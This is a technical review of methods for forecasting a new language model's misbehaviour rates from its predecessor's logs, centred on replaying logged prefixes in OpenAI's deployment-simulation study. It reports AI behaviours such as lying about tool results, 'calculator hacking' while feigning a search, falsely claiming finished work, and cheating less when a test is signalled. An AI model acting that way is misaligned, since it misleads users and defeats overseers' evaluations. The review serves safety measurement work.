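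*Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) describes this problem in general terms. The probability of moving from one summary to another is an average over the histories that share the first summary, weighted by how often a policy produces each. The log provides these weights for the old policy, but the calculation needs the target policy's weights, which are unknown. The problem disappears if all histories that share a summary have the same probabilities for the next summary. Weighting each logged transition by the full W would also remove the bias, but it would bring back the variance.

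### Topic labels, embeddings and hidden activations

*Abstract Reward Processes* (2024) defines the simplest kind of summary, a function that sorts all states into a finite number of groups. Topic labels, for example, are easy to assign and recur across conversations, so a developer can count transitions between them. But both histories in the table have the same topic, so topic labels can't distinguish them. A better label would add the turn number, the user's latest demand and whether an earlier reply was harmful, but every addition leaves fewer conversations in each group.

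Embeddings keep more of the text, but no two histories have exactly the same embedding. A fitted function merges histories only by giving similar weights to nearby points, so it is hard to see which ones it has merged. Liu and colleagues, who work on language-model agents, warn that two texts differing only in a negation may be close together in a standard embedding yet lead to entirely different events. They instead train their own encoder on logged transitions to separate texts with different consequences. A developer could do the same with users' reactions, though rare reactions would have little influence on the training.

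The model's hidden activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token, are another option. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, used them to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. In their theory, the state is the sequence of hidden vectors for all tokens so far, together with the latest token. In practice, they used only the last layer's latest vector, which is already a summary, and trained a small network on that vector by TD learning, with the correctness of the finished answer as the reward.

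This network was good at separating easy from hard questions before the model had written any tokens. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the network ranks a random easy question above a random hard one) was 94 percent on MMBench, 93 percent on ScienceQA and 86 percent on MathVista. Ranking questions by the consistency of the model's own answers gave 81, 78 and 79 percent.

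These results suggest that the candidate's activations on a logged prefix could be a good summary of how risky its next reply is. They give less reason to expect a good summary of what the user will type next, because the network learned only about the model's own answers. Zhu and colleagues also tested common outcomes, whereas harmful replies are far rarer than wrong answers.

### Learned harm values for partial replies

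Other researchers have trained models to predict harm or quality from an unfinished reply, which is the value function at the token scale.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define V as the probability that a partial reply will end safely if the same model completes it. Their method blocks any next token that would bring V below a threshold c. The exact V is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next token equals its present value. From this they derive an upper limit on how often the filter interferes with a reply that would have been safe anyway:

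c/(1 − c) · E[(1 − p)/p],

where p is the probability of a safe reply to a given prompt and the average is over safe replies. If p is 99.95 percent for every prompt, the filter affects at most 0.05 percent of safe replies at c = 0.5 and at most 0.45 percent at c = 0.9. The proof follows the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, among replies that end safely. These odds start at about 1 in 2,000 and stay the same on average, so they can rarely rise to even. A learned estimate of V need not be a martingale, so Einbinder and colleagues adjust the threshold on a separate set of safe replies from the same model.

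Reward models score how good a finished response is, and their scores for unfinished responses are usually close to noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) adds two terms to the training loss. One pulls the score at each token toward the final score, like a Monte Carlo estimate of a value, and the other pulls it toward the score at the next token, as in TD learning. Nikulkov tested whether the model, given only the first half of each response, could pick the one people preferred.

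| Base model | Ordinary reward model | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% |

Accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. Nikulkov also found that the intermediate scores only approximated true conditional expectations. This error matters more for a forecast than the accuracies in the table, because a model can pick the better of two responses and still misestimate the level of risk.

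Kapoor and colleagues compute the value instead of learning it. Starting from a prompt, they build a tree of likely continuations and have a classifier label the text at the end of each branch. They then use backward induction, working from the ends of the branches to the prompt and setting the value of each partial reply to the average of the values one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities. They ran this on 100 harmful requests with four small open models, all of which refused every request when they always chose the most likely token. The probability of reaching harmful text was still 0.211 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models.

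Because the tree omits unlikely tokens, it gives a lower bound on the probability of harm within the chosen length. If it keeps 99 percent of the probability at every token, it covers at least 82 percent of the total probability after 20 tokens, but the guarantee falls to 0.7 percent after 500. Even with only two branches per token, the tree has about a million endings after 20 tokens. For full replies, sampling from the candidate and grading the results takes far less compute and doesn't exclude unlikely tokens.

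All of these values depend on which model writes the continuations. Suppose a reply has begun with "Here is a harsher version". The old model might finish it harmfully 40 percent of the time and the candidate 5 percent, because the candidate often softens the message after agreeing to write it. A value function trained on the old model's log would still predict 40 percent. Nikulkov notes that the conditional expectation depends on the policy writing the rest of the text, although a frozen copy of his model still worked as a value function while reinforcement learning was changing the policy. Einbinder and colleagues' filter also changes the values. They prove that when it is on, the chance of a safe ending from any partial reply it can produce is at least as high as before. A developer can retrain the value function on continuations from the candidate, but then the old model's replies contribute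 nothing.

### Obstacles to computing the ratios

Even where the theory permits a correction, a developer may be unable to compute the importance ratios it needs.

Many models write hidden reasoning z before the visible reply a. The probability of the reply alone is

π(a|s) = Σ_z π(z|s) · π(a|s,z),

a sum over every possible line of reasoning. If the log includes the reasoning, the developer can use the ratio for z and a together, but this has more variance. The ratio for the visible reply is the average of the joint ratio over the old model's lines of reasoning that lead to the same reply, so it is another case of merging. This merging would cause no bias if the grader and the user see only the reply and the product deletes the reasoning before the next turn. But the sum has far too many terms to compute. Sampling lines of reasoning from the candidate does not help much, because nearly all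 of them make the exact words of the logged reply extremely unlikely, and a few rare ones dominate the average.

Sampling only the most likely tokens leaves a gap in coverage that grows with length. Suppose the candidate has a 0.1 percent chance at each token of choosing one that the old model's settings excluded. Then the old model could have written about 61 percent of the candidate's 500-token replies, but only 2 percent of its conversations of eight such replies. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* observes that a single excluded token leaves the ratio for the whole sequence undefined. The survey also calls the two distributions mutually singular, which would mean that they have no sequences in common, but its argument shows only that some of the candidate's sequences are missing from the log. It notes that data can at best provide bounds for the missing part. Without further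 assumptions, the harm rate in the missing 39 percent of replies could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

Truncation also causes errors in the weights of replies that are in the log. After excluding the unlikely tokens, the software scales up the probabilities of the rest. If a developer later computes the old model's probabilities without this scaling, they are too low and every ratio is too large. When the retained tokens hold 99 percent of the probability on average, the error is about 1 percent per token, or a factor of roughly 150 over 500 tokens. Self-normalising the weights doesn't fully remove this error, because it grows with the length of the reply and so differs between replies.

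If the candidate has a new tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, the two models no longer generate text in the same steps. The old model may have written a word as two tokens that the candidate treats as one. Ratios for single tokens are then meaningless, and the developer has to compare the probabilities of whole words or replies. The candidate's exact probability for a piece of text is the sum over all the ways its tokens could spell it, so scoring only the standard split gives a value that is slightly too low.

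Stored and recomputed probabilities can differ even for the same model, as happened with the clone in Landesberg and Narayan's test, because serving and scoring software may use different numerical precision or group the calculations differently. These small errors add up in the logarithm of the weight. With independent, roughly normal errors of 5 percent per token, the effective sample size for 500-token replies would fall to about 29 percent of the actual sample size, even if the two models were identical.

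DualDICE and related methods avoid most of these problems because they never use the old model's probabilities. They still need a function that assigns a weight to each piece of text, and they depend entirely on how that function merges histories. In practice, then, they can't avoid using a summary.

### Tests on dialogue logs

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested TD learning with a stationary-distribution correction on the logs of a general-purpose language model. Recent work on distribution ratios uses other data or has other aims. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, and *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* runs DualDICE on simulated robot arms. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation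 for LLM Agents* (2026) estimates ratios for turns of text but uses them to train agents.

ENIGMA, by Jiang and colleagues, is the closest test. It combines a DICE estimator with RoBERTa, a pretrained language encoder, and uses the full conversation as the state. In one experiment, 20 people each held five conversations with each of 24 agents that sold airline tickets, and scored the results. ENIGMA then estimated each agent's average score from the conversations of the other 23. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true scores, compared with 0.73 for a method that has the agent talk to a simulated customer. Among the better agents, the correlations fell to 0.89 for ENIGMA and 0.37 for the simulation method.

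A second experiment used 29 chit-chat agents and ten measures of conversation quality.

| Log used to evaluate each agent | Average correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| All other agents | 0.97 |
| Half of that data | 0.91 |
| A tenth of that data | 0.73 |
| Similar agents removed | 0.65 |

These are good results for a few thousand conversations. The exact weights, by the full-history identity, are products of importance ratios, which no network could have learned from so little data. ENIGMA probably worked because the encoder gave similar weights to conversations with similar meanings, and because the log usually contained agents much like the one under evaluation. The drop to 0.65 fits this explanation. A developer with one predecessor's log faces conditions closer to those in the last row of the table, unless the candidate is a minor update.

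The experiments also measured correlation across agents, which can be high even if every estimate is wrong by the same factor. The outcomes were common, and two results are reasons for caution about rare harms. LSTDQ, which solves for TD's fixed point, stayed at an estimate of zero when the only reward came at the end of each conversation. ENIGMA itself approached the true values only when its weights were rescaled to average exactly 1.

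In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022) applied DualDICE to a Google Assistant feature that talks about animals. At each step, the policy chose from up to 30 candidate utterances instead of writing text itself, and an encoder turned the conversation into a state vector. The logging policy was nearly deterministic, which would have made importance ratios fluctuate widely, so they used the form of DualDICE that does not need those ratios.

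For nine policies, they reported both the DualDICE estimate and the average score from raters who talked to the system, on a scale from −3 to 7. The correlation between the estimates and the human scores is about 0.57. Every estimate was below the human score, by 0.7 points on average, although the raters scored whole conversations and the logged scores were for single utterances. The policy that raters liked least later did best with real users, whose conversations with it were about 30 percent longer than with the existing system.

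Liu and colleagues ran the most relevant recent test, but they did not include stationary corrections. They compared estimators on logs of language-model agents that searched for information, shopped online or carried out tasks in text-based worlds. They varied the quality of each agent by mixing in random actions, then measured how well each estimator ranked the versions. The ratios for whole sequences spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

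| Estimator | Average rank correlation with true performance |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.48 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 |
| Learned simulator of the environment | 0.82 |

The 0.48 for self-normalised weights is misleading, because some of it came from ties between weights so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The simulator, Liu and colleagues' own method, was the only method with a positive correlation in all six settings. Five of those settings had only five versions to rank, and in one the 95 percent interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The simulator predicts what the environment will do after each of the agent's actions, so for a chatbot it would have to predict what users type.

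## Regenerating replies from logged conversations with the candidate model

Prefix replay takes users' messages from the log and has the candidate write only the next reply, so it doesn't need to predict what users type.

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation and describe five steps:

1. Draw user turns at random from the recent log. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including the user's message and delete the rest.
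2. Give each prefix to the candidate, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product, and let it write a reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and write graders for those that matter.
4. Freeze the graders, label the replies and report the harmful share as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the candidate's real replies and compare.

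In the example of the message to a former colleague, the old model's polite draft stays in the conversation even if the candidate would have written something else.

### What replay estimates

Replay samples the candidate's replies exactly but takes the states from the predecessor's log. As the log grows, the forecast converges to

Σ dμ(s) · hπ(s),

which is also what importance-weighted replies estimate. Replay gets there without importance ratios, so its standard error depends only on the harm rate and the number of prefixes, however much the two models differ.

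The forecast omits w(s). Because w averages 1 over the log, the omission changes the result by

J(π, old) − Σ dμ(s) · hπ(s) = Eμ[(w(s) − 1) · hπ(s)] = Covμ(w, hπ).

The forecast is therefore too low when the candidate leads conversations toward states where it is more likely to cause harm. In the earlier two-state conversation, replay would give 19.2 per 100,000 instead of 58.8. If the candidate doesn't change how common riskier states are, the covariance is zero and replay needs no correction.

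A developer can also draw several replies to each prefix. With k replies to each of n prefixes, the variance of the forecast is

Var(hπ) / n + E[hπ · (1 − hπ)] / (n · k),

and only the second term shrinks as k grows. Suppose that one prefix in 1,000 gets a harmful reply half the time and the others never do, which gives a harm rate of 50 per 100,000. Ten replies per prefix instead of one would cut the standard error by about a quarter, whereas ten times as many prefixes would cut it by two thirds. New prefixes are the better use of computing power until the log runs out.

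### OpenAI's test on four deployed models

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series reasoning models between August 2025 and March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed or unsafe content, such as harassment, and nine covered the model's conduct, such as lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 graded all the replies, and for the conduct categories it could also read the candidate's hidden reasoning.

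This produced 60 forecasts, one per category for each of three releases. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed prefixes from GPT-5.2's log and compared the forecasts with real traffic from the second and third weeks after release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes its GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered. The team filed the forecasts and the statistical tests in two rounds. The first was on March 6, before the model's release. The team then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. Both rounds were preregistered, but only the March forecasts existed before the model was in use.

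#### Direction of change

The easiest forecast is whether a category will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method for this uses "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Nine categories had forecasts from both methods for all three releases, which gives 27 comparisons.

| Changes included | Replay right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|
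| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All, without extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| At least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The last two rows leave out extremism because the challenging prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models, and Williams and colleagues counted each of the resulting ties as a wrong answer. Being unable to detect a category is a real weakness in a prompt set, but this one category accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six errors on large changes. In the other categories, replay gets two more of the ten large changes right than the challenging prompts do.

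Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of the changes of at least 1.5-fold. Each of these predictions compares simulated rates for the old and new models, so an error that affects both equally cancels out, but not in a forecast of the rate itself.

#### Size of the rate

The main preregistered hypothesis was that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than simply carrying GPT-5.2's rates forward. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the outcome. If K of N real replies fell in a category, the score was

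−[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. They averaged the difference in scores over the categories, then recalculated that average for every possible combination of reversed signs. The p-value is the share of combinations that favour replay at least as much as the real data do.

| GPT-5.4 forecasts | p-value against old rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
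| Filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed after release, before the team saw outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections improved the baselines' results. One error was in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and the other was a programming error in the challenging-prompt estimates. In the final analysis, replay scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories but worse on average. Williams and colleagues say that the final result against challenging prompts should not count as confirmatory. The forecasts filed before release did not significantly beat either baseline.

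The challenging-prompt estimates were also a fragile baseline. The researchers converted the share of failed prompts into a rate in real traffic by fitting a two-parameter line to three earlier models, separately for each category. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000 and replay predicted 12.0, while the actual rate was 11.4.

The individual forecasts show more than the averages. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

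| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4's realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

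Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the old rate could not have shown. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose. The score gives the most weight to common misbehaviour, so replay's success in the first category and its failure in the second nearly cancel out. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had a better average than the old rate. The test is weak evidence for or against replay because its result depends so much on one of 20 categories.

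Other summary figures make replay look better than the main test does. Across the 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and realised rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, and OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5-fold. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, which any sensible forecast will reflect. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the old rates, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

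Replay came closer to the actual rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI emphasises the first group because large changes matter most for safety. But the old rate's error is the size of the change, so this group consists of the categories where that baseline did worst. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change most.

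The direction of the errors also matters when deciding whether to release a model. Twelve of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low, including 8 of the 11 for disallowed or unsafe content.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the category with the largest error, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic from these deployments.

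When the researchers simulated GPT-5.1's deployment by replaying GPT-5's prefixes, their automated audit found calculator hacking. GPT-5's log could not have contained this behaviour, so no method that reweights logged replies could have found it. However, the discovery was retrospective, and calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, so the result is weak evidence of how well an audit would find rarer behaviours.

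Replay forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If the simulation used about 200,000 prefixes, the forecast corresponds to roughly three replies. Chance alone cannot explain the gap, because a rate of 35.2 would have produced about 70.

### Environment error and prefix error

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran a third simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own log. The ratio of forecast to realised rate then splits exactly into two factors:

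forecast / realised = (GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes / GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes) × (GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes / realised).

In the first factor, only the prefixes differ. In the second, the model and the source of the prefixes are the same, so any difference comes from the test environment. For example, the simulation might format the input differently, or its tools might respond in ways the real ones would not.

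With a perfect environment, the second factor would have been 1 and the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The environment therefore distorted the rate for calculator hacking at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They have since changed this, but they do not report new forecasts that would show how much it helped.

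The two factors can bias a forecast in opposite directions and cancel out. If old prefixes halve the forecast and the environment doubles it, the forecast will be correct, but fixing only the environment would leave it at half the true rate.

### What a state correction could have gained

The decomposition is the best available evidence on whether the distribution ratio w(s) matters in practice. A perfect w would have converted the old model's state shares into the candidate's, which would have changed only the first factor and could not have corrected problems with the environment. COP-TD, DualDICE or any other state correction could therefore have gained at most roughly 2.5-fold in any category of this release.

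The true gain would probably have been smaller, because the first factor also includes changes in users and the world between the two logs, which correcting for the policy does not remove. It also includes sampling noise, which is large for categories with few cases, so the largest of 20 observed differences tends to be bigger than the true difference for that category.

The ceiling is only rough because these influences can also hide an effect. If the candidate's earlier replies tripled the share of risky requests while a seasonal change halved it, the measured factor would be 1.5, but a state correction would still need to remove a threefold error. The ceiling also applies to only one pair of similar models with similar tools. The method allows a factor of three or more, as the two-state conversation shows, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold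 if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

Even so, state corrections could have removed at most a 2.5-fold error, whereas anyone able to make the test software match the product could have removed an error of at least eightfold. State corrections would also have required estimating w for whole conversations, with the variance and bias described earlier.

Using more recent prefixes is an easier way to reduce the first factor. Williams and colleagues drew theirs from a window of several weeks for breadth, but after comparing weekly rates they concluded that the most recent data might have been better. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between models, but above the 75th percentile the changes between models were larger.

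Some of the weekly variation must be noise. GPT-5's log has about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or fewer than 15,000 a week. A category with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice in an average week, and its measured rate could double or fall to zero by chance. Recent prefixes would plausibly help, but these data are not enough to tell how much.

### Whether the model can recognise the test

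A forecast from artificial prompts can fail because the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Replay should reduce this problem because it uses real prompts. Williams and colleagues checked whether it did for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had separate copies of the model classify conversations as real traffic or evaluations. They also used one monitor to search GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another to search for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it.

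| Measure | Real traffic | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation judged to be an evaluation | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment evaluations only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

All three rates for simulated deployments were within 2.6 times those for real traffic, and the first was 5.1 percent. Most of the real conversations that looked like tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

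This check was easier than a real forecast because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the candidate continues its predecessor's conversations and might detect that the earlier replies differ from its own. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring, since mentions of an evaluation appeared in GPT-5.4's reasoning in 2.7 of 100,000 replies on GPT-5.2's prefixes, compared with 2.2 of 100,000 after release.

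Later work shows how much behaviour in recognisable tests can differ from behaviour in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models they tested handled these situations worse in evaluations than in comparable production cases. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

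The error can also go the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 received a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used one environment. The result does not clearly contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also told the model what the benchmark measures.

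A developer therefore can't use a fixed conversion factor to turn a failure rate on tests into a harm rate. If newer models respond more strongly to signs of a test, as Fable 5.2 seems to, small flaws in a replay environment will matter more. A developer can detect such flaws only by repeating the comparison with real traffic for each model.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside auditors have no access to a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried replaying WildChat, a public set of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

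Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent production prefixes. They were right about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

WildChat is also an unplanned test of how much the state distribution matters. Its prefixes are two to three years old and contain replies from far weaker models, so they resemble the candidate's conversations much less than the predecessor's log would. If wrong state shares were a major source of error for ordinary chat, the forecasts should have been much worse than they were. However, both averages include environment error, which might hide part of the difference.

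*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. Forecast rates had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95 percent of forecasts were within about 11-fold of the actual rate. Within a category, the models' ranking on WildChat agreed moderately with their ranking in production (average rank correlation 0.57). GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking on these old conversations was similar to its rate in deployment.

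The agreement broke down for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. In the same post, they give an average error of 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories, including these six, so the two figures presumably use different kinds of average. Larger errors are to be expected in these six categories, because about two thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages and few conversations resembled an agent's work. State shares seem to matter little for the chance that a model insults someone, but a lot for behaviour that can only occur during a long task.

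External auditors usually cannot see hidden reasoning. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those models had a correlation of 0.973. Sheahan and Carroll say both methods may mostly measure common failures, such as invented facts. If so, we can infer little about dangerous behaviour from the agreement.

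### Simulated tools

An agent's next reply can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the log holds results only for the calls the old model made. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the missing results. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and it also simulated the tool results for the candidate, GPT-5.5.

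The simulator could consult four sources:

- the original run, so that an identical call got an identical result and temporary faults recurred;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could execute commands that needed no network;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A second model then saw a real and a simulated version of the final turn and had to choose the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6 percent of pairs when the simulator had none of these sources, and in 49.5 percent when it had all four. Perfect simulation would give 50 percent. Each source helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

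The result is impressive but provides little evidence about rare harm. If the simulation halved a misbehaviour rate of 50 per 100,000, even perfect detection of that difference would improve the discriminator's score by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The discriminator and simulator were also both based on GPT-5.4, and a discriminator based on a different model might detect other flaws.

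The more relevant check replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself. The misalignment rates were close to those in the real traffic, just about within the error bars. The same comparison had exposed the environment error in ChatGPT, so this result suggests simulated tools can keep that error small even for agents. But OpenAI had the complete state of the code for these tasks, which it would rarely have for customers' work.

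The simulation also indicated that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories when employees used it as a coding agent. Neither the paper nor the announcement compares this forecast with how GPT-5.5 then behaved, so the forecast doesn't add to the evidence on the simulation's accuracy.

The original run helps the simulator less as the candidate's actions diverge from those in the log, so coverage matters here too. However, the simulator can use the code and its general knowledge instead of putting a very large weight on a few logged cases.

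### Replaying more than one reply

Replay could in principle recover the missing w(s) if it were extended past the candidate's reply, with a simulated user writing the next message, the candidate answering it, and so on. After k such exchanges, states occur in the same proportions that COP-TD reaches after k passes of its backward recursion. COP-TD obtains these proportions by reweighting what real users did after the old model's replies, whereas extended replay uses the candidate's real replies and a simulated user.

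A developer can also start from logged opening messages and simulate everything that follows. This requires no ratio, since the openings do not depend on the model. It would also give the harm rate per conversation, which replaying single replies cannot. The remaining error would come from the simulated user, the tools and the grader.

Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, but they give no figures. The candidate's earlier replies may have had little effect on what users asked next, which would fit the small prefix error. Alternatively, the simulated users may not have been realistic enough to reproduce the effect. Environment error could also have hidden a modest improvement. The experiments therefore do not show that the second part of the mismatch is negligible.

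Earlier results on simulators are mixed. In Jiang and colleagues' airline test, a simulated customer predicted human scores less well than ENIGMA, which reweights the log. But that was in 2021, and current language models should imitate customers much better. Liu and colleagues' diffusion world model ranked versions of an agent better than any reweighting method. However, the environments it simulated are probably easier to imitate than people, and a good ranking does not show that the predicted success rates were right.

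Regenerating only one reply is harder to justify for long tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new long-running model after a series of incidents. It concluded that evaluations are most useful when they match real deployment in both the mix and length of tasks. It also argued that a safety system must consider the outcome a sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed. Replay with simulated tools can cover a long sequence of actions within one turn. But the forecast would miss harm that builds up over several turns if a grader that labels only the last turn would find each one acceptable.

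### OpenAI's use of the forecasts

OpenAI's later publications treat replay as one method among several. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection that include alignment, sandboxes, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) groups deployment simulation with monitoring of training and internal use, and covers fixed evaluations and adversarial audits in separate sections.

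When OpenAI announced the method in June, it wrote that the results had already informed mitigations and deployment decisions. It also acknowledged that occasional large errors make the forecasts less trustworthy for these uses, because a predicted jump in some misbehaviour might be an artefact of the simulation. Underestimating a misbehaviour is more dangerous. A developer that allowed at most 20 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies would have approved GPT-5.4 on the forecast of 1.7, then learned from its users' conversations that the rate was 33 higher than forecast.

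## Changes in users, tools and graders that policy correction does not cover

Every estimator so far assumes that the model is the only thing that changes. The same people open conversations in the same way, they and their tools respond to a given reply as before, and the grader makes the same errors. Let x be the opening message and uₜ whatever comes back after reply aₜ. The probability of a conversation after release, divided by its probability in the log, is

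[p_new(x) / p_old(x)] · ∏ [π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)] · ∏ [p_new(uₜ|sₜ,aₜ) / p_old(uₜ|sₜ,aₜ)].

Importance ratios supply only the middle product, which corrects for the change in policy, and the distribution ratio w(s) is an average of that product. Both methods, like prefix replay, leave the factors for users and tools at 1, which amounts to assuming that users and tools respond to a given context as they did in the logs. The expression also omits the grader's errors, so none of these methods corrects for them.

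In the two-state conversation, the forecast using the exact ratio was 58.8 per 100,000. Suppose users change after release, so that conversations move from the ordinary to the risky state after 8 percent of replies instead of 4. The risky share then rises from 2/17 to 4/19, and the actual rate is 105 per 100,000.

A developer who knows the first factor, v(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x), can weight each logged prompt by it in both replay and reweighting. Whether the developer can do this depends on what has changed.

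### New users and new tasks

A more capable model attracts people and tasks that its predecessor did not. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed people who first appeared in Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs between April and September 2024. The mix of tasks changed considerably over that period. The table's last column gives the weight a developer would have needed to turn the first mix into the final one.

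| Task | First ten days | Last ten days | Weight v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 0.79 |
| Gathering information | 12.7% | 19.2% | 1.51 |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 1.90 |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.32 |

If all other tasks are treated as one group, these weights leave an effective sample size of about 87 percent of the log, whereas token ratios can reduce it to almost nothing. But calculating the weights requires knowing the task mix after release, which a developer could guess from earlier releases or measure in a limited release to a few thousand people. The weights also don't correct for changes within a category, and new users may want different things from "generating text" than old ones did. Nor can they correct for tasks that are missing from the log.

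Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot with WildChat, the public dataset that outside auditors can replay. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active users, and many of its later entries were templated prompts that looked like automated use. An auditor who wants a rate for ordinary users would therefore need to reweight the data too.

### New tools and system prompts

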